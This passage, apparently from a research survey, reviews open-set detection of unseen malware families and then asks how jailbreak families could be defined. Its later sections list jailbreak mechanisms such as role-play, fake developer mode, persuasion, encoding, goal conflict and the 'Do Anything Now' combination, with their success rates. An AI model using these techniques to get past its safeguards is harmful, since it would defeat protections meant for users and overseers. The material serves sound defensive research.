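Jia and Chan tested their method on the same Microsoft collection as Hassen and Chan, again training on six families, withholding three, and averaging 30 runs. The table shows the results after fine-tuning with cross-entropy. Its last column is calculated the same way as for ii-loss.

| Transformation in pre-training | AUROC | Average share of unseen-family samples caught at false positive rates up to 10% |
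|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | 0.918 | 53% |
| Node dropping (removes some functions) | 0.914 | 53% |
| Subgraph sampling (keeps one part of the graph) | 0.626 | 18% |
| FCG-shift | 0.938 | 61% |
| FCG-random | 0.947 | 63% |

Subgraph sampling did so badly because it discards information, more than 90% of it by Jia and Chan's estimate. A malware call graph typically consists of about 15 pieces with no calls between them. The sampling follows calls at random from a starting point, so it never leaves the piece where it began. Even after fine-tuning on complete graphs, the F1 on known families was 0.000, which suggests that the classifier rejected nearly everything.

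Node dropping and subgraph sampling had generally helped in earlier work on molecules and social networks, so a transformation that is harmless for one kind of graph can be very damaging for another. Renumbering is safer because it provably preserves every call, whereas few ways of rewording a prompt could be proven to preserve its meaning.

The benefit of renumbering was uneven. With triplet loss, which works much like CADE's contrastive loss, FCG-random raised the AUROC on the Microsoft data only from 0.929 to 0.933. With cross-entropy on the Android collection, it raised the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.854, but the share caught at low false positive rates fell from 21% to 19%. Jia and Chan tested for statistical significance only against OpenMax, not against the same network without pre-training.

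Pre-training also made the classifier reject more samples from some known families. In one set of Microsoft experiments, it rejected 73% of samples from unseen families after pre-training, up from 48%. But it recognized only 48% of samples from the known family Vundo, down from 73%, and rejected the rest as unknown. Outlier scores had risen for both known and unseen families, though more for the unseen ones.

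### Separating content from transformation

A representation can retain traces of a transformation even when the network has learned to undo it. In *Feature Decoupling in Self-supervised Representation Learning for Open Set Recognition*, Jia and Chan (2022) tried to separate out those traces by splitting each representation into six "content" numbers and three "transformation" numbers. The network reconstructs the original graph from the content numbers and uses the transformation numbers to predict which transformation produced its input. After pre-training, Jia and Chan discard the transformation numbers and fine-tune the rest.

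The split added little on the Microsoft data with cross-entropy. AUROC was 0.914 without pre-training, 0.941 with the ordinary autoencoder and 0.945 with the split. At false positive rates up to 10%, the split caught an average of 60% of unseen-family samples, slightly fewer than the ordinary autoencoder's 64%. One possible reason is that the loss only ensures that the transformation numbers contain information about the transformation, and does not penalize the content numbers for containing it too.

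### Looking for shared behavior instead

Another approach is to run the malware and record what it does. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Malware Representation based on Execution Sequences*, recorded the requests that each sample made to Windows, such as opening a file or contacting a server. They wanted a representation that captures the behavior members of a family share and leaves out whatever is peculiar to one sample. They inferred what to ignore from the family's members rather than starting from a fixed list of transformations.

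Some of the cleaning removes variation directly. If a program repeats a request, the system keeps only the first one, and it replaces details such as the exact folder name with general symbols. An alignment algorithm then finds sequences of requests that recur within a family. Huang and colleagues trained a network to pick out the requests in these sequences, and represented each trace by the average of the vectors for the requests the network picked. They gave each new trace the label of the most similar training trace.

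Huang and colleagues report that 97.65% of traces matched their own family, but this covers only 383 of the 508 test traces. The network picked no requests in the other 125, so it had nothing to compare. The 374 correct matches are 74% of the full test set. The test set was also easier than a real stream of malware, because the researchers had already removed more than half of their labeled traces for having too little behavior in common with others.

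Behavior shared within a family is also not always distinctive. One pattern in the Allaple family is to look up Windows network settings and load a standard encryption library, and at least three other families do the same. Huang and colleagues had assumed that such patterns would distinguish families, but acknowledge that their results do not support this. They withheld no families from training, but an unseen family with equally ordinary behavior could easily end up next to a known one.

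### Where code invariance stops being exact

Renumbering the vertices of a finished graph loses no information, but the graph itself may be wrong. Of the 10,868 labeled Microsoft samples, Jia and Chan used only the 10,260 that their software could parse correctly. A deployed detector would have to handle the other 6% or so as well. Even a successful disassembly can miss functions that an attacker has put in an unusual part of the file, or calls whose destination the program computes only while running.

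Function grouping introduces more errors. In MinHash, a common form of locality-sensitive hashing, the chance that two functions get the same value equals the proportion of their features that they share. If a variant slightly changes 20 functions, and each still shares 90% of its features with the original, the chance that all 20 keep their values is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Practical systems combine several hashes to improve these odds, but they must also avoid grouping unrelated functions.

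Packing is a more serious problem because it hides most of the code. A packed program unpacks itself when it runs, so its behavior stays the same, but a disassembler mostly finds the unpacking routine. For this reason, *MutantX-S* (Hu, Shin and colleagues, 2013), a system that clusters malware by its instructions, was meant to complement tools that observe behavior. Those tools can also fail, because some samples detect that they are being observed and act differently.

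Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2024), in *Navigating Concept Drift and Packing Complexity in Malware Family Classification*, measured the effect of packing on a network that reads the first 200 opcodes of a program. They trained it on 20 Windows families and tested it on the following year's samples. Packed samples made up about 28% of the test data and 67% of the errors. The error rate ranged from 22% for samples packed with the tool MPRESS to 64% for those packed with DxPack. Packing is probably not the only cause of the errors, because it was concentrated in a few families that may have been difficult to classify anyway. The network also classified the AutoIt family with 98% accuracy, although over a third of that family's samples were packed.

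Of the misclassified samples packed with a tool called Petite, the network assigned about 90% to a single family, Wacatac. Guldemir and colleagues explain that if one family dominates a packer's samples in the training data, the network learns to assign anything with that packer to that family. The representation can therefore place copies of the same program far apart if they are packed with different tools, and unrelated programs close together if they are packed with the same tool. For open-set recognition, the second failure means that a new family could pass as a known one by using a familiar packer.

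Removing every trace of packing and other obfuscation can also be a mistake. Guldemir and colleagues list one of the nine Microsoft families, Obfuscator.ACY, simply as "obfuscated malware." If obfuscation is the main thing its members have in common, a representation that ignored it would make the family unrecognizable. In Jia and Chan's experiment, the network without pre-training assigned 22% of unseen-family samples to Obfuscator.ACY, more than to any other known family.

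No computable representation can be the same for every pair of programs that behave identically and different for every pair that don't. Comparing representations would then be a test for whether two programs are equivalent, and no such test can work for all programs. Take any program P. Let Q be a program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints a word, and let R be a program that runs forever and prints nothing. Q and R are equivalent exactly when P never finishes, so a test for equivalence would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

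This result matters less for malware families than it may seem, because even a perfect test for equivalence would not sort malware into families. Members of the same family often behave differently, and members of different families sometimes behave alike.

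## How reliably are unseen malware families rejected?

Rejection rules have worked very well on some malware families withheld from training and badly on others. In one recent test, a detector rejected unseen families no more often than known ones. The evidence that classifiers need a rejection rule is stronger than the evidence that these rules work reliably.

### What happens without a rejection rule

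*BODMAS*, by Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues, describes 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows programs collected between August 2019 and September 2020. The malware comes from 581 families, compared with nine in the Microsoft collection. Analysts at a security company curated the family labels, although most come from scripts that combine the verdicts of several antivirus products.

They first trained a detector to separate malware from harmless programs, using only the first month of data. They set its threshold so that it flagged at most 0.1% of the harmless programs in a validation set. Over the next twelve months, its monthly miss rate ranged from 1.4% to 5.8% for malware from families in the training data, and from 6.3% to 43% for malware from unseen families. The 43% rate came in the first of those months, October 2019. The monthly rates imply that unseen families supplied only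 about 3.5% of that month's malware but nearly a third of the misses. The detector still caught 57% of the malware from unseen families that month, so a program from a new family often resembles older malware closely enough for a detector to catch it.

A classifier that sorts malware into families does much worse, because it has no correct label for a new family. Yang and colleagues trained one on ten families. The correct family was among its top two guesses for more than 98% of later samples from those ten families, but for only about 20% to 60% of all later malware, which is close to the highest possible for a classifier that knows only ten families. Training on more families raised accuracy on malware as a whole but lowered it on the known families, to 70% or less in some months with 40 families. Yang and colleagues attribute one sharp drop to the family sfone, which had 52 training samples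 and then produced 2,491 new ones in two months. They argue that classifiers should be trained to handle unseen families, but they did not test a rejection rule.

Without a rejection rule, a classifier may put many samples from unseen families into the same known family. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AndroTruth* on 8,172 Android samples from 187 families, which they labeled from published expert reports. They trained two classifiers on samples from before a given year and tested them on families that appeared later. With the split at 2020, one classifier assigned 41% of the 2,896 samples from 87 unseen families to a single known family. Across both classifiers and three split years, this share ranged from 13% to 41%.

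The 41% may come mostly from one large family. The banking trojan Godfather has 1,173 samples in the collection, about 40% of 2,896, and most of them appeared well after 2020. If the classifier assigned all of Godfather to one known family, that alone would explain nearly all of the 41%.

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. The malware includes 1,380 families, only ten of which appear in every year up to 2024. Detectors were trained on apps from 2013 and 2014. One of them, LightGBM, missed 1.7% of malware from months held back from those two years, an average of 51% in 2016 and 2017, and an average of 64% from 2018 onward. The yearly rates behind these averages vary widely.

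The detector's F1 fell from 97% to 59% and then 47%, but F1 overstates the decline in the last years. The 2025 data contain 23 malicious apps and 44,640 harmless ones, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 446 false alarms and make at most 23 correct detections. The share of malware missed does not depend on this imbalance, so it is better evidence of drift. But Haque and colleagues did not distinguish misses on new families from misses on new variants of old ones, so it is unclear how many a rejection rule for new families could have caught.

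### Favorable results

Some families form several separate clusters, and a single center placed between them is far from all of their members. Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2025), in *Addressing Malware Family Concept Drift with Triplet Autoencoder*, therefore gave each cluster its own center. They trained an autoencoder on groups of three samples: an anchor *a*, a sample *p* from the same family and a sample *n* from a different one. Besides the usual reconstruction error, the loss includes

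triplet loss = max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + margin)

where the distances are between representations. With a margin of 10, if *p* is 2 units from the anchor and *n* is 3, the loss is 4 − 9 + 10 = 5. If training moves *n* to 4 units away, the loss is zero.

The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then finds dense clusters within each family and sets isolated samples aside. Each cluster's threshold is the distance from its center to its farthest remaining member, so a single stray sample cannot loosen the threshold, as it could in MDENet.

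Guldemir and colleagues used the same eight Android families as CADE and withheld each in turn. Their method averaged an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for CADE, which they reran. When they replaced their clustering with a threshold based on the median absolute deviation, as in CADE, the new network still reached 0.78, so most of the improvement came from the network.

They also tested the method on seven large families from BODMAS. F1 depends on the share of test samples that are unseen, so the table also gives the F1 of a detector that flags everything. This baseline is calculated from the sample counts and assumes that unseen samples count as positives, as they do in CADE's tests.

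| Withheld family | F1 of the triplet method | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| berbew | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| ganelp | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| dinwod | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| small | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| sillyp2p | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| mira | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| sfone | 0.51 | 0.74 |

The method did extremely well on the first four families. On mira it was barely better than flagging everything, and on sfone it was clearly worse than that. Guldemir and colleagues also left out several difficulties that a deployed detector would face. They excluded packed samples, used only large families, and withheld only one family at a time. They trained on older samples of the known families and tested on newer ones, but they tested on all samples of the withheld family, old and new.

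A company that already has a family classifier may prefer a rejection rule that requires no retraining, such as MaxLogit, which Leveni, Mistura and colleagues (2025) used in *Malware families discovery via Open-Set Recognition on Android manifest permissions*. MaxLogit rejects a sample if the classifier's highest raw score, before softmax, is below a threshold. Softmax discards the overall level of the scores. For example, raw scores of (10, 2, 1) and (1, −7, −8) give the same probabilities, but a MaxLogit threshold of 5 would accept the first sample and reject the second because their highest scores are 10 and 1.

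They applied this rule to gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, and used only the list of system permissions each app requests as input. In one test on 5,560 Android apps, they treated 54 families as known and 125 very small ones as a single unseen class. Average recall per class was 84%, compared with 86% for the closed-set classifier on known families. But the unseen class makes up at most one fifty-fifth of that average, so the average barely reflects how well the classifier rejected unseen families. When they kept only the ten largest families as known and treated the rest as unseen, the open-set classifier handled 71% of samples correctly, compared with 93% for the closed-set classifier on the known families alone.

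They chose a threshold meant to reject 0.5% of known samples. They had too little data to hold any out, so they set the threshold on the training samples, and they acknowledge that the real false positive rate would be higher. They also ignored dates when they split the data.

On a second collection, 499 apps from a security company, the method had trouble when either Alien or Cerberus was the withheld family. Alien is a newer version of Cerberus and requests similar permissions. The company has used the system since 2023, and hundreds of the samples it flagged belonged to families missing from the training data. But Leveni and colleagues could not judge conclusively how well it detects new families, partly because no completely different Android malware family had appeared recently.

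A third favorable result comes from turning each program's bytes into the pixels of an image. Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues (*Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis*, 2026) trained a network on 96,769 such images from 453 families and tested it on 17 families absent from training. It reached an open-set AUROC of 0.905. For 73% of test samples, the most similar image in a labeled gallery came from the right family. The 73% measures identification rather than rejection, because the gallery has to contain labeled examples of the new families.

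A detector with an AUROC of 0.905 can still miss many unseen samples at a practical threshold. If the scores of known and unseen samples followed normal distributions with equal variance, this detector would catch about 58% of unseen samples at a false positive rate of 5%, and about 32% at 1%. Real scores may not follow such distributions, so these figures are only illustrative.

### A negative result on call graphs

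*Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result from one of the most careful tests so far. The test used FCG-MFD, a collection of function call graphs, to find out whether a detector would reject unseen families better if it had information about communities, which are groups of functions that mostly call one another.

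Community statistics partly reflect how large and dense a graph is, so Zhu and colleagues subtracted the part that a linear model could predict from eight general measures, such as the number of functions and calls. They added the remainder to the representation from a graph neural network and used the distance to the nearest family center as the outlier score. For comparison, they built a second score that used the eight general measures instead.

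Before splitting the data, they removed graphs with conflicting family labels and kept only one graph from each group with the same structural signature. They then withheld one family at a time (BazaLoader, Mirai, Zeus, winwebsec and WannaCry) and trained three networks for each withheld family. They did not use samples from the withheld family to train the networks or choose the threshold, which they set at the 95th percentile of scores for known-family samples held out from training.

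The table compares the two distance scores with three simpler ones calculated from the classifier's outputs. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many families, and energy combines all the classifier's raw scores into one number. The last column shows the percentage of known samples each score would reject if its threshold were low enough to reject 95% of unseen ones. Random guessing would also reject 95% of known samples.

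| Outlier score | AUROC | Known samples rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.615 | 71% |
| Energy | 0.607 | 77% |
| Low top probability | 0.601 | 72% |
| Distance, with community features | 0.532 | 92% |
| Distance, with general measures | 0.520 | 89% |

With the threshold set on known samples, the community score accepted 94.93% of known samples, almost exactly as intended, but rejected only 4.48% of unseen ones. It rejected a slightly larger share of known samples (5.07%), so a flag from this detector would give an analyst no reason to suspect a new family. Adjusting the threshold slightly would not have helped much, because most of the accepted unseen samples had scores well below it.

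In all five experiments, adding community features did slightly improve family classification among the known samples that the detector accepted. Zhu and colleagues explain that classification and rejection use different geometry. A detector only needs to find the nearest center to classify a sample, but to reject it, the detector needs to determine whether even that center is too far away.

Suppose a sample is 4 units from its own family's center and 5 from another family's. If a new feature increases the second distance to 8, the classifier is less likely to confuse the two families. But the sample's outlier score, which is its distance to the nearest center, is still 4, the same as for any sample from an unseen family that lies 4 units from its nearest center. Better classification of known families therefore does not imply better rejection of unseen ones, and nothing in this score ensures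 that new families fall far from the known centers.

Compared with the general measures, the features also raised the AUROC by 0.11 for winwebsec but lowered it by 0.08 for WannaCry. Larger graphs tended to get lower outlier scores, so the score partly measured a program's size. With only five families, even an effect in the same direction for all five has a *p*-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, just above the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

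Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying classifier was weak. Its F1, averaged over the known families, was only about 0.25. One likely reason is that the network received only the number of calls each function makes and receives, and nothing about the instructions inside it. A network that can barely distinguish the known families probably won't place unseen ones far from all of them. The comparison between scores is still fair because all the scores used the same network, but the experiment is only weak evidence that rejection would fail with better representations.

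### Why published results differ so much

With the same design and collection, the triplet method's F1 ranged from 0.51 to 0.99 depending on which family was withheld, probably because some unseen families resemble known ones more closely than others do. The case of Alien and Cerberus supports this explanation, but Guldemir and colleagues did not test it for mira or sfone.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the measured rejection rate. In the FCG-MFD test, the same community score rejected 95% of unseen samples with a threshold chosen from the test labels, but only 4.48% with one chosen from known samples alone. The first threshold would be useless in practice because it also rejected nearly all known samples. A study that reported only the share of unseen samples rejected could therefore make the same detector look very good or very bad.

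CADE's F1 on the eight Android families was 0.96 in its own study and 0.62 in the later one, perhaps because of a similar difference in measurement. CADE's developers measured how well an analyst would do by working down a ranked list, while Guldemir and colleagues applied a threshold. The two teams also trained the network differently, which could have contributed, and nobody has separated the two causes.

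The effect of the number of known families has been tested only over a small range. CADE's recall fell as the number rose from 5 to 15, which suggests that a more crowded representation leaves less room for new families. But Deshagouni and colleagues trained on 453 families and got a high AUROC. Training on many families may help a network learn features that also distinguish new ones, but this is conjecture, because their data and method differ from CADE's in many other ways.

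There is strong evidence that the order of the data affects classification, but little evidence about its effect on rejection. When Bai and colleagues split their samples at random, both classifiers were more than 96% accurate. When they trained on earlier samples and tested on later ones from the same families, accuracy was between 8% and 33%. Neither classifier could reject a sample, but it seems likely that many of the later samples would also have been far from their family's center and caused false alarms. In LAMDA, a version of CADE trained on 2013 data flagged some later samples from families that recurred every year.

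Duplicates probably make results look better too. If nearly identical programs are in both the training and test sets, test samples from known families will closely match training samples and be easy to accept. Copies within a withheld family can also make one easy detection count hundreds of times. Zhu and colleagues removed duplicates but did not repeat the experiment with them left in, so the size of this effect is unknown.

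Wrong family labels could bias results in either direction. Bai and colleagues examined 7,243 samples that two automatic labeling tools had both assigned to a family. In 25% of cases, the tools agreed with each other but not with the expert reports. Both tools labeled some Godfather samples as Cerberus, the family Godfather descends from. If researchers used such labels to withhold Godfather from training, some of its samples would remain in the training data as Cerberus, and the detector would learn to accept them. None of these studies measured how much such errors affect rejection.

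### How strong a precedent is malware?

Malware research shows that a detector can recognize many unseen families without any examples of them, but not that it will do so reliably. CADE's test on a month of new Windows malware is still the best evidence in favor, because it combined data in date order with about 160 unseen families, although it used at most 15 known families. No later test combines many known families, data in date order, duplicate removal, an accurate classifier and a threshold chosen without unseen samples.

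The detectors also seem least reliable when a new family develops from an old one, as Alien did from Cerberus. Such families are common enough to matter, and analysts may disagree about when a variant becomes a new family. Even in the better tests, where a flag is a good reason to investigate a sample, the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the sample belongs to a known family.

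## What would make a jailbreak family new?

Malware analysts can look for shared code or a shared builder, but jailbreaks have no such ancestry to check. People copy and reword each other's prompts, and two people can invent the same trick independently. Researchers therefore group jailbreaks by how the prompt gets past the safeguards, by the method that generated it, by a block of text that attackers reuse, or by the skills it combines. An attack is often new under one of these definitions but not under another.

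### Grouping by mechanism

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sorted jailbreaks into seven families by the main way they get around a model's safety training. They refined earlier taxonomies using 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked an Italian language model, Minerva-7B. The table shows how many conversations used each family and how often those attacks succeeded.

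| Family | What the prompt does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role, or sets the request in a story or research project | 696 | 15.1% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model is in a developer mode or already jailbroken | 100 | 11.0% |
| Persuasion | Uses argument, authority, praise, urgency or threats | 250 | 14.4% |
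| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a long or complicated task, or splits it into pieces | 289 | 13.1% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the request with misspellings, codes or rare languages | 139 | 9.4% |
| Goal conflict | Gives the model an aim that competes with safety, such as never refusing | 624 | 11.9% |
| Data poisoning | Fills the conversation with false premises or examples of compliance | 198 | 17.2% |

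Requests that used no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. Many conversations appear in several rows. The seven counts total 2,296, but only 1,254 conversations used any technique, so the average attack used at least 1.8 families.

Under this definition, an attack is new if its mechanism fits no known family, so novelty depends heavily on how broad the families are. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, studied prompt injection, a related attack in which text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. They derived six classes and compared them with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes, some of which covered jailbreaks. Of these categories, 779 fit at least one of the six classes, and the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. This is good evidence that the six classes cover the known attacks, but it also means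 that a classifier trained on all six would almost never receive an attack from an unseen class. The six classes divide into 34 techniques, and new entries are much more likely at that level. The seven jailbreak families also divide into about thirty techniques.

Damianakis and Psounis would add a class only if it works through a mechanism that no existing class covers, doesn't fit as a technique within an existing class, appears in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and calls for a different kind of defense. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, similarly look for other attacks that use the same mechanism before they keep a new branch. These are sensible rules for a taxonomy, but a defender wants to recognize the first attack of a new kind, before there are other examples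 to compare it with.

### Grouping by generating method or reusable text

The closest counterpart to a malware builder is an algorithm that writes jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests two Anthropic models against "four families of automated jailbreak attack." If each algorithm defines a family, any attack from a new algorithm belongs to a new family. This definition is easy to apply in an experiment, because the researchers know which program wrote each prompt.

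But a new algorithm may produce an old trick, and an algorithm that uses a language model to write its prompts can produce a role-play one time and a fake emergency the next. The definition is also of little use for handwritten prompts. Giarrusso and colleagues treat automation as a separate dimension, and Damianakis and Psounis leave the search method out of their taxonomy. A defender who sees only the prompt often can't tell what produced it.

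A family could instead be a reusable exploit text. Piet and colleagues collected 76 exploits from the website JailbreakChat, each with a placeholder where users insert a payload. They built a test for whether a suspicious prompt contains such an exploit. A language model removes the payload, and the system inserts ten others, each asking for a different kind of harm. If the responses contain at least five kinds of harm, the prompt counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic uses a similar idea in its draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. One of the scale's four scores depends on how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on.

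The payload test can identify an exploit whatever its wording, but it does not show whether two exploits belong to the same family. If every text is its own family, light rewording creates a new one. Grouping rewordings into one family requires deciding how much rewording to allow, and the natural criterion is that the trick stays the same, which is the definition by mechanism again. The test also excludes jailbreaks written for a single payload, and its result depends on the model, since an exploit that works on one model may fail on another.

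### *Adversarial Déjà Vu*: new attacks from old skills

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier attacks. A skill is a small reusable tactic, such as presenting a harmful request as academic research. They found this tactic in both PAP, which relies on persuasion, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which generates attacks automatically.

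Their automated pipeline examined attacks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. For each example, it took the original harmful request and the jailbreak built from it, and identified the skills involved. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports 16,901 extracted skills, many of which were presumably near-duplicates. The researchers used the attacks from before August 15, 2024 to build a dictionary of more basic skills, called primitives, and kept the later attacks for testing. In sparse dictionary learning, each skill is a vector x, approximated as

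x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

where the d's are the primitives and all but a few of the weights w are zero. The finished dictionary had about 397 primitives, which a language model named and described.

Skills from the later attacks needed an average of only about five to seven primitives each from the dictionary. As the dictionary covered more of the earlier attacks, it explained these later skills better, until the improvement leveled off. Dabas and colleagues interpret this as a sign that attacks are becoming less novel.

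However, a dictionary can describe a new attack without having predicted it. The date cutoff kept later skills out of the dictionary, but the method selected primitives and weights after seeing each new skill. There are about 5 trillion ways to choose six primitives out of 397, even before assigning weights, so it is not very surprising if one of them resembles a new skill. The result would be more convincing if the same dictionary were much worse at describing ordinary, harmless writing instructions.

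The test period also lasted only about three months, and published attacks often build on one another. Another possible explanation for the leveling-off is that later attacks contain something the dictionary misses, no matter how many earlier attacks it covers.

Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT) is a better test of prediction because the model is trained before it is exposed to the new attacks. The method rewrites harmful requests using combinations of skill primitives, such as a request for executable code and a story that invokes authority, and trains a model to resist the rewritten requests. On Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, it reduced harmful responses to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns, while refusals of harmless requests remained low. An open-weight model trained this way also resisted most attack families better than OpenAI's o4-mini, with a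 similar rate of unnecessary refusals. Resistance depended on the range of skills covered in training as well as the amount of data, and resisting attacks that combined many skills required training on deeper combinations.

These gains are fairly good evidence that later attacks share a lot with earlier ones. They don't show that anyone could have listed the later attacks beforehand, and refusing a new attack is not the same as identifying it as new. If the hypothesis is right, an open-set classifier trained on individual skills will rarely encounter an unseen skill, but one that treats every combination of skills as a family will constantly encounter unseen families.

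### Three hard cases

The table shows which of three attacks each definition would class as a new family. It assumes that the training data contains all of the attacker's tricks, but not the particular translation or combination.

| Definition | Old role-play, new topic | Old trick, new language | Two known tricks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | No | No, if translation is a known technique | Usually no |
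| Generating method | No, if the method is the same | Only if a new method produced it | Only if a new method produced it |
| Reusable exploit text | No | Yes, unless translations count as the same text | Yes |
| Skills | No | No, if translation is a known skill | No |

The first case is the easiest because the new topic changes the payload but not the exploit, so the family is not new under any of the four definitions. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, treat the attack and the type of harm as separate dimensions for this reason, and test attacks across eleven types of harm. An open-set detector should therefore assign the old role-play to its known family even if nobody has used it to ask about that topic before.

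Translation is harder to classify because it can be either a change of wording or the trick itself. Damianakis and Psounis count translating an instruction into another language as obfuscation. Giarrusso and colleagues also put rare languages under obfuscation, but give them their own category. A role-play translated into Zulu would then belong to two families, impersonation and obfuscation. Yet most of the students' attacks on Minerva were in Italian, and only 139 of the 1,364 conversations are labeled as obfuscation, so Italian did not count as a disguise for a model trained largely on it. Whether a language is part of the exploit therefore depends on the model under attack and cannot be determined from the prompt alone.

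Taxonomies differ most clearly in how they classify combinations of tricks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate category for "mixed attacks," so combining two known tricks can move a prompt into a different category. The MLCommons taxonomy assigns each prompt to exactly one of its seventeen lowest-level categories, according to the prompt's dominant mechanism. Its developers argue that overlapping categories lead annotators to disagree and make results hard to compare. But a single label leaves out the other tricks in a prompt, and combinations are common. In a set of 4,663 prompt-injection templates, Damianakis and Psounis found that only 38% belonged to a single class. The "Do Anything Now" jailbreak combines fictional framing with goal conflict, so a classifier that must assign it to one family will fail to record at least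 one of these tricks.

### How good are the labels?

Malware labels come mostly from antivirus products, which often label the same program differently. *Beyond Labeling* (2019) compared antivirus labels for 1,196 malicious programs with labels from YARA, a system of hand-written matching rules. Each YARA family corresponded to an average of 4.2 antivirus labels, some of which may have been names for its subfamilies. Researchers use tools such as AVClass to combine the antivirus labels, but Bai and colleagues point out that these tools can pass on an error that several products share.

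*MOTIF* (2021) tested AVClass on 3,095 samples with reliable labels, and AVClass gave the correct family name only 47% of the time. It was better at grouping related samples, though it still made many errors, with a precision of 76% and a recall of 67%. The grouping figures matter more for open-set recognition, because a classifier can still learn a family that has the wrong name, but not one whose samples are scattered among other families.

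Jailbreak labels come from researchers' own taxonomies and can look much cleaner. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label attacks, then compared its labels for 300 of them with labels that Damianakis assigned without seeing the model's answers. The F1 score was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. But Damianakis also helped design the taxonomy, and one class applies to about 99% of attacks, which makes agreement easier. The result shows that a model can apply these definitions consistently, but not whether another team would have drawn the same boundaries. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 schemes, they found that no two divided attacks in the same way.

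Results were much worse on a harder task than labeling a single text. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to read 91 successful jailbreak conversations, each with several turns, and name the techniques likely to make the model comply. On average, it identified only 22% of the correct families, or 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy.

The definition of a jailbreak also varies between collections. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 prompts labeled as jailbreaks in the JailbreakHub collection and found only 938 reusable ones. Many of the rest were role-plays written for one purpose, which a broader definition might include.

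When an antivirus label is wrong about a program's origin, an expert can often correct it by examining the code. But two jailbreak taxonomies can put the same prompt in different families without either being wrong, so high agreement within one taxonomy can't show that its families are the ones a detector should learn.

### A working definition

From here on, a jailbreak family is a group of prompts that use the same technique to get past a model's safeguards, whatever their topic, wording or origin. A technique is about as specific as role-play or refusal suppression. Using the seven broad families instead would leave almost nothing to discover, while treating each exploit text as its own family would make almost everything new. A prompt can belong to several families. A family is unseen if the detector's training data contains no example of its technique, alone or combined with others.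 Translation counts as a technique only when the change of language itself helps defeat the safeguards.

This definition leaves out new combinations of known techniques, which can still be dangerous. In the attacks on Minerva, forcing the start of the model's answer while pairing a harmful goal with a legitimate one succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%), compared with 14% overall. The definition also fits machine-optimized strings poorly, because nobody may know why a particular string works. Damianakis and Psounis classify such strings by their appearance, but two equally meaningless strings could defeat a model for different reasons. Experiments also often withhold an attack algorithm or a data source instead of a technique, so the training data may still contain a supposedly unseen attack type under another name.

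## Why is paraphrase invariance harder to define than code invariance?

A detector for jailbreak families has to place different wordings of the same technique close together. Malware researchers can state a similar requirement exactly, because renumbering the nodes of a call graph is reversible and leaves the program unchanged. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a paraphrase. Even with one, a harder problem would remain, because a paraphrase can preserve a prompt's meaning and still stop the jailbreak from working.

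### What code has that text lacks

For a call graph, the changes to ignore include every reordering of the functions, and software can check whether two matrices describe the same graph. Paraphrase has no agreed set of changes, so in practice the set is whatever a language model produces when asked to reword a text. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used the same small model to rephrase chatbot responses and then judge which versions kept the meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the judge's precision on highly similar pairs was over 90%.

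One of their own examples shows that such judgments are debatable. They treat the refusals "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as equivalent, but only the second implies that the user asked for something unsafe.

Paraphrase is also not transitive, so small changes can add up to a different meaning. For example, a review that calls a film superb could be changed in steps to call it excellent, very good, good, decent, acceptable and finally mediocre. Many readers would accept each step as a paraphrase but reject the last version as a paraphrase of the first. Equality is transitive, so a representation that gave every text the same vector as its paraphrases would have to give all seven reviews the same vector.

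A weaker rule would only require paraphrases to lie within some distance of each other. If that distance is 0.5, the six steps can add up to 3 units, the radius of the families in the earlier two-dimensional example. The defender must therefore decide how much rewording to tolerate. Renumbering requires no such decision, because it never changes the graph, however many times it is repeated.

Paraphrase invariance is also harder to define because no fixed rules determine what a text means, so two careful readers can disagree about whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning, and neither has to be wrong. With code, the processor's rules determine what a program does, even though no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing.

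Two prompts could perhaps count as equivalent if they have the same effect on the target model, which would take the processor's place, but they may not be equivalent for another model. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models and found that a jailbreak's success on a second model depends on how strong it is on the first and how similarly the two models represent inputs.

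### Same meaning, different effect

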